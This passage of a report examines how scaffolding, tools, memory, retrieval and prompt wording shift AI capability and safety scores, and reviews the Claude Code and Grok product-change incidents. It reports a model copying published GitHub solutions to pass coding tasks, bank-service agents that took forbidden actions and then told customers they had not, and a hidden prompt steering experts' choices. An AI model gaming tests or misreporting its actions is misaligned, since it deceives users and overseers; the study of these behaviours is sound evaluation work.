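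Open-ended work showed the opposite pattern. In ProgramBench, where the model has to rebuild an entire program with only a working copy to experiment on, OpenCode consistently helped only the newest models. On the full set of 200 programs, it raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. A bug fix often involves a few functions and a fairly standard procedure, which a strong model can manage with a command line. Rebuilding a program takes much more exploration, and Hu and colleagues conclude that only a capable model can make use of the extra scaffolding. However, the comparison across all ten models used just 70 of the programs, so it is uncertain how capable a model must be for OpenCode to help.

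Apparent trends can also come from the limits of the test. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested five scaffolds on four small models. One scaffold required a reply format that none of the models could follow reliably, so its scores stayed low at every size and the gap between it and the other scaffolds grew as their scores rose. At the largest size, the two best scaffolds both scored perfectly on 8 of the 18 tasks, which narrowed the gap between them. Depending on which scaffolds they compared, Wang and Huang could have reported that the effect of scaffolding rises or falls with model size.

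An evaluator therefore can't assume that a stronger model needs less elicitation (effort to find its best performance). A long cyberattack, with unfamiliar systems and many possible routes, is probably more like rebuilding a program than fixing a known bug. If so, the pattern on open-ended tasks is more relevant to dangerous capabilities.

### The ARC-AGI-3 example

A recent frontier model's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much memory settings alone can matter. The benchmark places an agent in simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number a first-time human player needs. A perfect score means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline, so an agent that scores 70% has not necessarily failed 30% of the games.

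*Results*, the leaderboard run by the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on 17 November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this run used an adapter for OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize statement that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

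ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, at a cost of $19,000. ARC Prize explained the two setups when it tested an earlier version. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows long. A model that loses what it has learned about a game has to use extra actions to relearn it, and the benchmark penalises every extra action.

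OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on ARC-AGI-3 by enabling two settings, retained reasoning and the condensing of long conversations (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). In the same month, an outside team had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. Part of that gain came from a larger inference budget, because the team reran games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

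The choice of setup even changes which model comes first. On the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026), ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. On the leaderboard, Fable 5.2 has 97.72% and trails Astra. The standard setup is useful for comparing models because it gives them all the same memory arrangement. A company that builds a product with the provider's own memory features should expect performance closer to the adapted result.

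### Tools and network access

The effect of adding or removing a tool can be hard to predict. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, the number of the 45 hardest tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one, apparently because the remaining tools could do the same work. In a case collected by Zhang and colleagues, the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. But when Hu and colleagues added four file tools to a scaffold that had only a command line, scores on ProgramBench rose by 4.6 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

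Tools can also help by directing effort. One ProgramBench task was to rebuild jq, a program for processing data files. In the basic scaffold, the agent ran 133 experiments on the original program, and its version passed 25% of the tests. When Hu and colleagues added file tools, specialised helper agents and other features, the agent ran 43 experiments and its version passed 68%.

Network access can matter more than any of these tools. While repairing their benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are 16% of the 731 tasks in the set at that stage. Copying solutions is cheating on a coding benchmark, so they cut off the network. An attacker would have no reason to do so, since an agent that can look up a published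 exploit doesn't need to invent one. A test without internet access may therefore measure the model's own skill well but underestimate what it can achieve in use.

### Inference budget

More computation on a single attempt does not always help. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 experiments, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one, because failing agents kept going. The 50-minute limit cut off 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs, but 65 of those passed on the work already done. Without the limit, the model could therefore have passed at most 13 more tasks, or 2 points.

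Saving computation can lower an agent's performance. When Hu and colleagues compressed the agent's history on ProgramBench, the text sent to Qwen3.7-Max fell by 54% and its score fell by 4.9 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the text fell by 77% and the score by 3.9 points. The compression probably removed requirements and debugging details that the agent needed later. On ARC-AGI-3, the agent did much better when its history was condensed, but there it also retained its earlier reasoning.

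Making extra attempts is a more reliable way to use computation to solve more tasks, provided that the user can tell which attempt worked. If two identical runs disagree about 13% of tasks, as Liu and Han found on the hardest set, the share of tasks that at least one of them solves is 6.5 points higher than the average score of a single run. That is more than most changes of scaffold achieved. More attempts can increase the gain further. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, because some tasks are beyond the model however often it tries, so 64% is an upper estimate for a mixed set of tasks.

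Scaffolds affect how many attempts a given budget buys. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, with success rates only 1.5 points apart. Liu and Han found that each task GLM-5.3-Flash solved cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Changing the scaffold can therefore double or triple the number of tasks a user gets done on a fixed budget, even when the score stays about the same.

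### What the numbers imply for a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A model has the capability if it reaches the threshold in any realistic scaffold. A failure in one scaffold is therefore weaker evidence than a pass, because the model may still pass in another, as GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 13% to 95% shows.

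The average effect of a scaffold is the wrong basis for a safety margin, because users keep the scaffold that works best with their model, and attackers will too. The average difference between two products may be close to zero even when one pairing of model and scaffold gains 14 points.

Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 50% on a test of 45 tasks, and the model solves 18, or 40%. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of 27% to 55%, so the model's true success rate could still be above the threshold. With 445 tasks and the same success rate, the interval narrows to 36% to 45%, and the developer could reasonably conclude that the model falls below the threshold with the scaffold tested. A better scaffold that added 14 points would still raise the score to 54%.

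No single margin fits every case. A margin of five points might cover a switch between mature coding products on ordinary repair work, but 30 would not have covered the outside team's ARC-AGI-3 result. These experiments measured performance on fixing software, answering questions and playing games, so the effects on hacking or biological tasks could be larger or smaller. A developer can find out only by varying the scaffold, tools, network access and number of attempts on the threshold test itself. Each variation needs repeat runs so the developer can tell a gain in capability from a lucky run.

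## How much does safety behaviour change when the weights stay the same?

Changing the scaffold usually moves safety scores by only a few points when averaged over several models. But a single model's score can rise or fall by more than 15 points, and retrieved documents or new instructions can have even larger effects. Safety behaviour here means what a system tends to do in use, such as how often it breaks a rule, tells users what they want to hear or refuses a harmless request. A success in one scaffold can establish that a system has a capability, but a rate of misbehaviour measured in one configuration may be higher or lower in another.

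### Six models in three scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six models the same 2,617 test items, once directly and once in each of three scaffolds. After exclusions, this produced 60,112 scored answers. Gringras registered the hypotheses and main analyses in advance and used the model versions available in February 2026. The items came from four benchmarks:

- BBQ asks about short passages that invite a stereotyped answer.
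- TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions.
- A set of opinion questions measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe.
- XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras combined, mix dangerous requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

All except the last are multiple-choice tests. In this study, ReAct gave the model a calculator, a scratchpad and a search over the text of the question. In the critic scaffold, a second call to the same model reviewed the draft answer, and the model could then revise it once. Map-reduce split each question into sub-questions, sent each one to a separate call (a worker), and used a final call to combine the workers' answers. The table gives the percentage of safe answers in direct use and the percentage-point change with each scaffold.

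| Model | Direct use | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | no data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
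| All models | 75.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 | +0.4 |

ReAct and the critic each lowered the average by a statistically significant amount, but both drops were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered the average by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce had large, opposite effects on two models. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 49.0% of its direct answers and 32.2% of its answers under map-reduce, while Llama 4's rate rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The other three models moved by less than 5 points, so the changes nearly cancel and the average rises by 0.4 points. A company whose product ran on Opus 4.6 would miss a drop of about 17 points if it read only the average.

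Averaging over different kinds of question also hides changes. The critic's small overall effect includes gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy, but also a large loss on BBQ questions where the passage contained the answer. Accuracy on those questions fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

Map-reduce lowered TruthfulQA scores by 19.3 points and BBQ scores by about 8, but raised scores on the refusal benchmark by 8.4. Part of that rise is a real improvement, since GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37% of harmless requests, down from 57%. However, Llama 4 also refused fewer of the dangerous requests, 83.2%, down from 94.4%. The benchmark has three harmless requests for every dangerous one, so a model can score higher just by refusing less often.

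### Why splitting the task lowered scores

Map-reduce lost information when it passed tasks to the workers. Suppose a passage mentions a young and an old job applicant, and the question asks which of them struggled with the computer. The passage doesn't include this information, and one answer option is "cannot be determined". The call that splits the task might write the sub-question "Who struggled with the computer?" and leave out the options, so the worker wouldn't have "cannot be determined" as a choice. The final call receives the original question and options, but it also receives the worker's answer, which may name one of the applicants.

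Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs to see what reached each call. In 75 of them, the question included answer options when the scaffold began to split it. Options appeared in only 8 of the 423 worker calls.

Two controls suggest that the extra calls did not cause map-reduce's lower scores. When three workers each received the whole question, the models gave 772 safe or correct multiple-choice answers out of 1,100, the same number as in direct use. Asking the models to reason at length before answering changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered scores on the same 200 questions by 5.5 to 30 points.

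Gringras then restored the options to every worker's prompt and ran another 200 questions. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama 4. The new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, so some of the recovery may have come from that instruction.

The sub-questions given to the workers may also explain the opposite results on sycophancy. Some repeated the user's political leaning, values or stated opinion, and others left them out. Opus 4.6 repeated these details for half of the questions, and resisted the user's view on 19% of those and 46% of the rest. Llama 4 repeated them for only a quarter of the questions, and resisted the user's view on 12% of those, close to its usual rate, and 36% of the rest. Leaving out the user's opinion may therefore have made Llama 4 less sycophantic,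 while repeating it may have made Opus 4.6 more so. But Gringras found this correlation after the fact, and it may have another cause. The questions that lead a model to mention politics may also be the ones on which it is most inclined to agree.

### How much of this is measurement?

The form of a question can change a safety score even without a scaffold. Gringras gave five of the models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Open-ended answers scored 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The order of the models also changed, and the one that resisted users' opinions most often was GPT-5.2 in the multiple-choice version (57%) and Opus 4.6 in the open-ended version (75%).

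Each of these gaps combines a change of format with a change of grader, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model graded the open-ended ones. The gaps therefore don't show that the models behaved better or worse. A developer who tested a bare model with multiple-choice questions and the finished agent with open-ended ones could report a 20-point improvement in sycophancy that came entirely from the change of test.

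Under map-reduce, DeepSeek V3.2's rate of stereotyped answers to ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9%. The lack of answer options doesn't seem to make models more biased, because 99.2% of open-ended answers were safe. The increase probably happens when the final call has to convert answers to fragments of a question into one of the original options. Users who never ask multiple-choice questions might not see this failure, but a scaffold that drops something else a worker call needs, such as a patient's age, could still harm them.

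The choice of grader can reverse a finding. For DeepSeek V3.2, the language-model judge gave a 3.6-point rise, but a keyword search for refusals would have given an apparent 14.2-point fall. Gringras calculates that the keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

Gringras describes at length a conflict in the study's design. Opus 4.6 was both a test subject and the main model used to build the test software, so details such as the prompt layout may favour it. With Opus 4.6 excluded, map-reduce still lowers the average by 5.6 points, but the small effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer significant. Ruling out subtler bias would take an independent team and software built with a different model. An earlier Claude model also wrote the sycophancy questions.

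The scaffolds had no retrieval, long-term memory or external tools, and the models used a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs. The near-zero result for ReAct is therefore weak evidence about agents that take actions. Gringras also did not test for deception or for assistance with weapons and cyberattacks, so the scores do not measure the effects on those behaviours.

### Agents in a simulated bank

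Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested customer-service agents at a simulated retail bank, where their tools could refund fees, make transfers and cancel loans. The bank's 1,746-word manual paraphrased parts of European Union law. Four open-weight models of moderate size each handled 156 cases in each of five scaffolds, giving 3,120 episodes. A program scored the agents' actions and messages, counting an episode as correct if the agent did everything required and nothing forbidden.

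One scaffold looked up all the relevant records in advance and asked the model for a single structured decision. Another ran the model in a tool loop with the full manual in the prompt. The remaining three each changed one feature of that loop. In the first, the agent had to search for the rules. In the second, it received a long customer history. In the third, a second call to the same model had to approve each account change and message.

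Averaged over the models, the share of correct episodes ranged from 87.3% with search to 92.1% with the reviewer. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next varied more, from 82.1% to 93.6%, and was the best of the four models with the reviewer and the worst with search. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash varied by only 1.9 points.

The scaffold's effect was statistically significant for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and not for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but this alone does not establish that the two models respond differently, because similar results can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold by chance. The proper test, a direct comparison of the effects across the four models, gave p = 0.07, which is suggestive but inconclusive. Gringras's data, with nineteen times as many observations, leave little doubt that models differ in this way on question-answering benchmarks.

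The individual features had modest effects. The reviewer cut the rate of violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the agents refuse more permitted requests. The long customer history raised the rate to 11.1%, although every entry was harmless. When the agent had to search, violations were more common when the search returned no relevant rule (17.1%) than when it returned one (10.3%).

Some failures persisted in every scaffold. Customers can withdraw from a loan within 14 days, and the agents handled only 67% to 71% of withdrawal cases correctly because they miscounted the days. The reviewer did not help, probably because it was the same model and made the same mistake.

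Scaffolds also affected whether the agents told customers the truth about their actions. In 26% of the episodes with a violation, the agent took a forbidden action and then told the customer that it hadn't. An evaluator who read only the conversation would record a correct refusal. The rate was highest, at 41%, in the scaffold that asked for a single structured decision. That scaffold had the model list its actions before writing its message, and in several episodes the model corrected its date calculation partway through the message, after it had already listed the withdrawal. These figures are approximate, because language models judged the messages and a scripted follow-up from the customer may have prompted the denials.

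Huyut tested models with extended reasoning turned off, and stronger models might count the days correctly. Results also vary by field. On SABER, a 2026 benchmark for coding agents that Huyut cites, the rate of harmful violations was nearly the same in three agent frameworks.

### Retrieved documents

Companies add retrieval to make answers more accurate, but it can also make them less safe, even when the source is trusted. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested eleven models at Bloomberg. They asked each model 5,592 harmful questions, first without retrieval and then with five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Most of the models gave more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

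Harmful documents explain little of that rise. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 31.5% of the time with those sets and 7.9% of the time with the rest, which gives the overall rate:

0.053 × 31.5% + 0.947 × 7.9% ≈ 9.2%

The harmless sets contribute about 7.5 of those 9.2 points, so a deployer who removed every harmful document would still have most of the problem.

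In some cases, the model put harmless information to harmful use. For example, it turned an article about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it added harmful details from its own knowledge, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training does not prepare a model for requests to summarise sources. However, the version with documents also had different instructions, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the documents from that of the instructions.

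The effect of adding harmless documents also varied by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Gemma-7B's rate fell, but Gemma was poor at using documents and refused 22% of harmless questions in a separate test. Some adversarial prompts that defeated a model's safeguards in direct use failed once the software added documents, so a test without retrieval can overstate some risks and understate others.

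In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested which documents matter by choosing them directly instead of relying on a search. They put 346 harmful questions to five newer open-weight models under four conditions. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered accurately, so a lower figure is safer.

| Model | No documents | Documents include the answer | Related documents without the answer | Unrelated documents |
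|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

All five models became much more dangerous when a document contained the answer, even though every document came from Wikipedia. Documents merely related to the question raised the rate of dangerous responses only for Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, and automated judges of harmfulness found the same split. These results support the earlier warning about harmless documents for some models but not all.

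Unrelated documents gave the lowest rates, so a longer input alone is not enough to weaken a model's safeguards. But a model may decline because it can't find the answer in the documents rather than out of caution, and it might comply once someone adds the right one. A safety test run before that document was added would not reveal this risk.

### Changes to instructions alone

Changing only the wording of a scaffold can change behaviour. In a further experiment, Gringras built three scaffolds that made the same four calls and differed only in how strongly they told the model to look for problems. The mildest version changed BBQ scores by less than 4 points. The strongest instruction to look for bias lowered scores for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mistral Large 2. Most of the loss came from questions whose passage contained the answer, where the share of "unknown"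 answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6%.

A similar instruction to look for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by up to 18.7 points. A deployer who adds a sentence about caution may therefore see an improvement on one test and miss a loss on another.

Instructions can also interfere with each other. When Gringras gave GPT-5.2 a restrictive benchmark prompt inside a scaffold called the Recursive Language Model, the scaffold stopped working properly in all ten cases. Both sets of instructions had to share one system prompt.

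Some changes of wording have little effect. Huyut told the bank's agents that they would be judged on customer satisfaction and sales, and made the customers impatient. Violations rose only from 8.8% to 9.7%, which could be chance. A task description can affect an agent's conclusions even when it contains no instruction. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents drew different conclusions from identical numbers when the stated subject changed. They reached a positive conclusion most often when it agreed with the model's prior beliefs and least often when it conflicted with them.

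In an experiment at Anthropic, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured how a system prompt affects the people who use an agent (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*). They asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with Claude Code and recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the choices the specialists faced, each between two defensible options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost.

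KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes how a coin flip determined which option Claude Opus 4.8 would favour, without the participants knowing. A hidden system prompt gave the model its side, but also told it to stay honest, leave the data intact and change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way.

On the four choices of method, participants chose a given option in about 86% of cases when the agent favoured it and 14% when it favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 points. The agent's stated preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But its preferences on method alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The prompt seems to have influenced the conclusion mainly through the analysis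 that led to it. Only 15% of participants mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

Every version of this agent would probably have passed a standard honesty test, since each one made a truthful case for a reasonable option. The difference shows up only when someone compares many sessions with different prompts.

The result comes from one model and one task, and Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun. Lasser (2026) points out in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* that the task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are harder to sway on matters they care about.

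### Which findings carry over

Findings about what a model can't do are the most likely to hold in a new configuration. The bank's agents miscounted days in all five scaffolds, and the fix would be ordinary code that counts the days for them. Some good behaviour was also stable, as the agents almost never broke rules about the order of steps, such as checking a customer's identity before disclosing a balance.

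Large safety differences between models are more likely to persist across scaffolds than small ones. In the Bloomberg study, the ranking from safest to least safe mostly held when the software added documents, with Gemma-7B as the main exception. The bank's four models were within 8 points of each other in any one scaffold, and their order changed between scaffolds. But even a clear lead can disappear. Qwen-2.5 was the third safest of five models without documents and the least safe when the documents contained the answer.

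A failure rate measured in one configuration is a poor guide to the rate in another, especially when the new configuration changes what the model reads. If a model rarely gives harmful answers without retrieval, that is weak evidence that it will rarely do so with a document library. A safeguard that helps one model may also not help another. The critic scaffold raised Llama 4's overall score by 3.8 points but lowered GPT-5.2's by 3.9.

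As with capability, small tests can miss real changes. Gringras calculates that 500 cases per configuration give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 5.8 points from a score of 90%. By the same calculation, 100 cases give that chance only if the fall is at least about 15 points, which is roughly the fall that map-reduce caused in Opus 4.6.

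## What has gone wrong when deployed products were changed?

Working AI products have gone wrong mainly when an employee changed them without approval or when the company approved a change whose effects its tests had missed. The best-documented examples are Anthropic's Claude Code in spring 2026 and xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025. Both companies traced the faults to instructions or software around the model.

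### Three changes to Claude Code

From early March 2026, users complained that Claude Code's work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. None of them affected the API, which other developers use to call the same models.

| Change | In effect | Models affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster but less capable work |
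| Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn |
| System prompt instruction limiting the length of responses | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse coding, by 3% on one evaluation |

The first two changes overlapped for twelve days, and the third began six days after both had ended. Each affected a different share of users. For example, someone who never left a session idle would not have encountered the bug. Together, the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Its staff and evaluations also could not reproduce the problems initially.

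The first change lowered the default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the interface seemed frozen. Anthropic's internal tests had already shown that the model was much faster on most tasks and slightly less intelligent at medium effort, but the company wrongly expected users to prefer the speed. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added notices saying so, but most stayed on the default.

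The second change was meant to save money when a user returned to an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that the model has the reasons for its earlier edits. The software was supposed to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every request for the rest of the session. The agent became forgetful and repetitive, and chose tools oddly. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' usage limits faster, because the altered history no longer matched the stored copy that lowers the cost of repeated requests.

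This bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It describes idle sessions as a corner case, but Simon Willison (2026) disagrees in his blog post *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. He had eleven idle sessions open and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. A test plan based on how customers used the product might have included a session resumed after an hour.

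### Why weeks of testing missed the prompt's effect

Anthropic made the third change because Opus 4.7 wrote more than its predecessor. It told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, so the company released the instruction with the new model.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction. Anthropic says the instruction did harm in combination with other prompt changes.

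The account omits the size of the test sets and whether 3% means percentage points. One poor result among several evaluations could be partly due to chance, although a drop in two models makes that less likely. The original tests may have covered the wrong tasks or too few tasks. By Liu and Han's figures, even a 445-task comparison would probably miss a three-point drop.

Anthropic promised several new controls:

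- It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep measuring the effect of individual lines.
- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and instructions written for one model should reach only that model.
- Any change that might reduce intelligence will get a trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release.
- More staff will use the exact public version, and the company's automated code reviewer will be able to read more of the surrounding code.

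Some evidence supports the last promise. When Anthropic reran the review of the faulty code with the relevant repositories available, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Restricting instructions to one model would have kept the length limit from Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, but not from Opus 4.7. The extra steps apply to changes that might lower intelligence, so a prompt edit that made the agent ask for confirmation less often, with no loss of coding ability, might not qualify for them.

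Some users also wanted to be told about changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes one who objected that Anthropic had published benchmark results under an older system prompt and then changed the prompt without notice. Customers' own records were also useful evidence. The article describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing to editing first. Her findings broadly match the causes Anthropic identified, although Anthropic's account does not confirm all of them.

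### Grok in May and July 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on the social network X. An xAI statement quoted in the Associated Press' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial politics was 'unauthorized'* (2025) said an employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. Grok began bringing up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives examples of these questions, which were about the streaming service HBO, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match.

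xAI already required a review of prompt changes, and the employee got around it. The company did not say who could approve a change or how the employee had avoided the review. The behaviour stopped within a few hours, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not skip the review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. This was the second such failure in three months. In February, after Grok had briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation, an xAI co-founder had also blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change.

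At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code that the Grok account depended on, and the update unexpectedly brought back a set of discarded instructions, according to xAI's explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok then posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without any prompting from users.

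xAI removed instructions experimentally to find the ones responsible, and named three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post, and a third to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these led Grok to put engagement above its core values and to reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech. The update was live for 16 hours. Staff had noticed the bad replies that morning, so by xAI's own times Grok kept posting for at least three hours after they knew. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

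A second change makes the cause harder to confirm. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's public prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI removed that line on July 8, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The passages Engadget quotes neither mention this line nor give figures from xAI's experiments, so outsiders cannot judge how much each change contributed.

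xAI had promised in May to publish its prompts, but this did not help much here. Willison found that the published history was missing the line about offending politically correct people. xAI updated the history by hand, so it could differ from the prompt in use.

### Which step of change control would have helped?

In the May incident, xAI had an approval step but did not enforce it. Better tests would not have prevented the change, because the employee submitted nothing to test. At the implementation step, the deployment software should block any prompt that lacks a recorded approval. As a second safeguard, a configuration audit that automatically compares the running prompt with the approved one could have raised an alarm within minutes.

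A stricter approval board would probably still have approved Claude Code's length limit, because the test results it saw were good. The weak steps were impact analysis and verification. An impact analysis would have listed all three models that received the instruction, the kinds of task that need long explanations, and the other recent prompt edits. Testers could then have chosen evaluations that covered them.

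xAI does not say whether anyone approved the July update, but it does not call it unauthorised either. If it went through the normal process, this was also a failure of impact analysis, because reviewers had to trace a code change to the instructions it would add. Inspecting the complete prompt that the new code produced would have revealed the old lines. Verification could then have included threads that already contained hate speech, where Grok's instruction to match the tone was most dangerous.

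The change to reasoning effort was a poor decision, even though the test results behind it were roughly accurate. Anthropic would not have learned what its customers preferred by testing the model more, but it might have learned this from a gradual release.

The most obvious failures ended soonest. The May change lasted a few hours and the July update 16 hours, while the reasoning bug lasted 15 days. The length limit lasted only four days, but Anthropic found its effect while investigating earlier complaints. Without those complaints, a 3% drop could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

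### How often do such changes occur?

Developers change the software around their models far more often than most software companies release updates. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, studied five open-source coding agents between March 2025 and February 2026. The agents averaged from 1.5 releases a week (OpenHands CLI) to 18 (OpenCode), while over the same period the code editor VS Code averaged 0.8 and GitHub's command-line tool 0.6. The agents' releases were also smaller, with 7 to 14 code changes each, compared with 421 for VS Code.

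Counting only stable releases gives lower figures for some products. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) lists 175 stable releases of OpenAI's Codex in about sixteen months. Ben Sghaier and colleagues count 518 releases in under ten months, probably because they include previews. Claude Code had 494 stable releases in about eighteen months, or nearly one a day.

Many of these releases do not change the model's instructions. Paixão and colleagues ran almost every stable release of five agents with the same short prompt and recorded the first request each sent to its model. Ignoring differences in dates, version numbers and similar details, they found that 29% of 1,867 updates changed the instructions or the tool definitions. Some changes were large. Version 2.1.69 of Claude Code replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool for finding others, which shortened the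 request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The next version, a day later, restored the 18 definitions.

The 29% figure leaves out other changes that can alter behaviour. The recordings would have missed two of the three Claude Code problems, one because the analysis excluded settings such as reasoning effort, and the other because the bug appeared only after a session had been idle.

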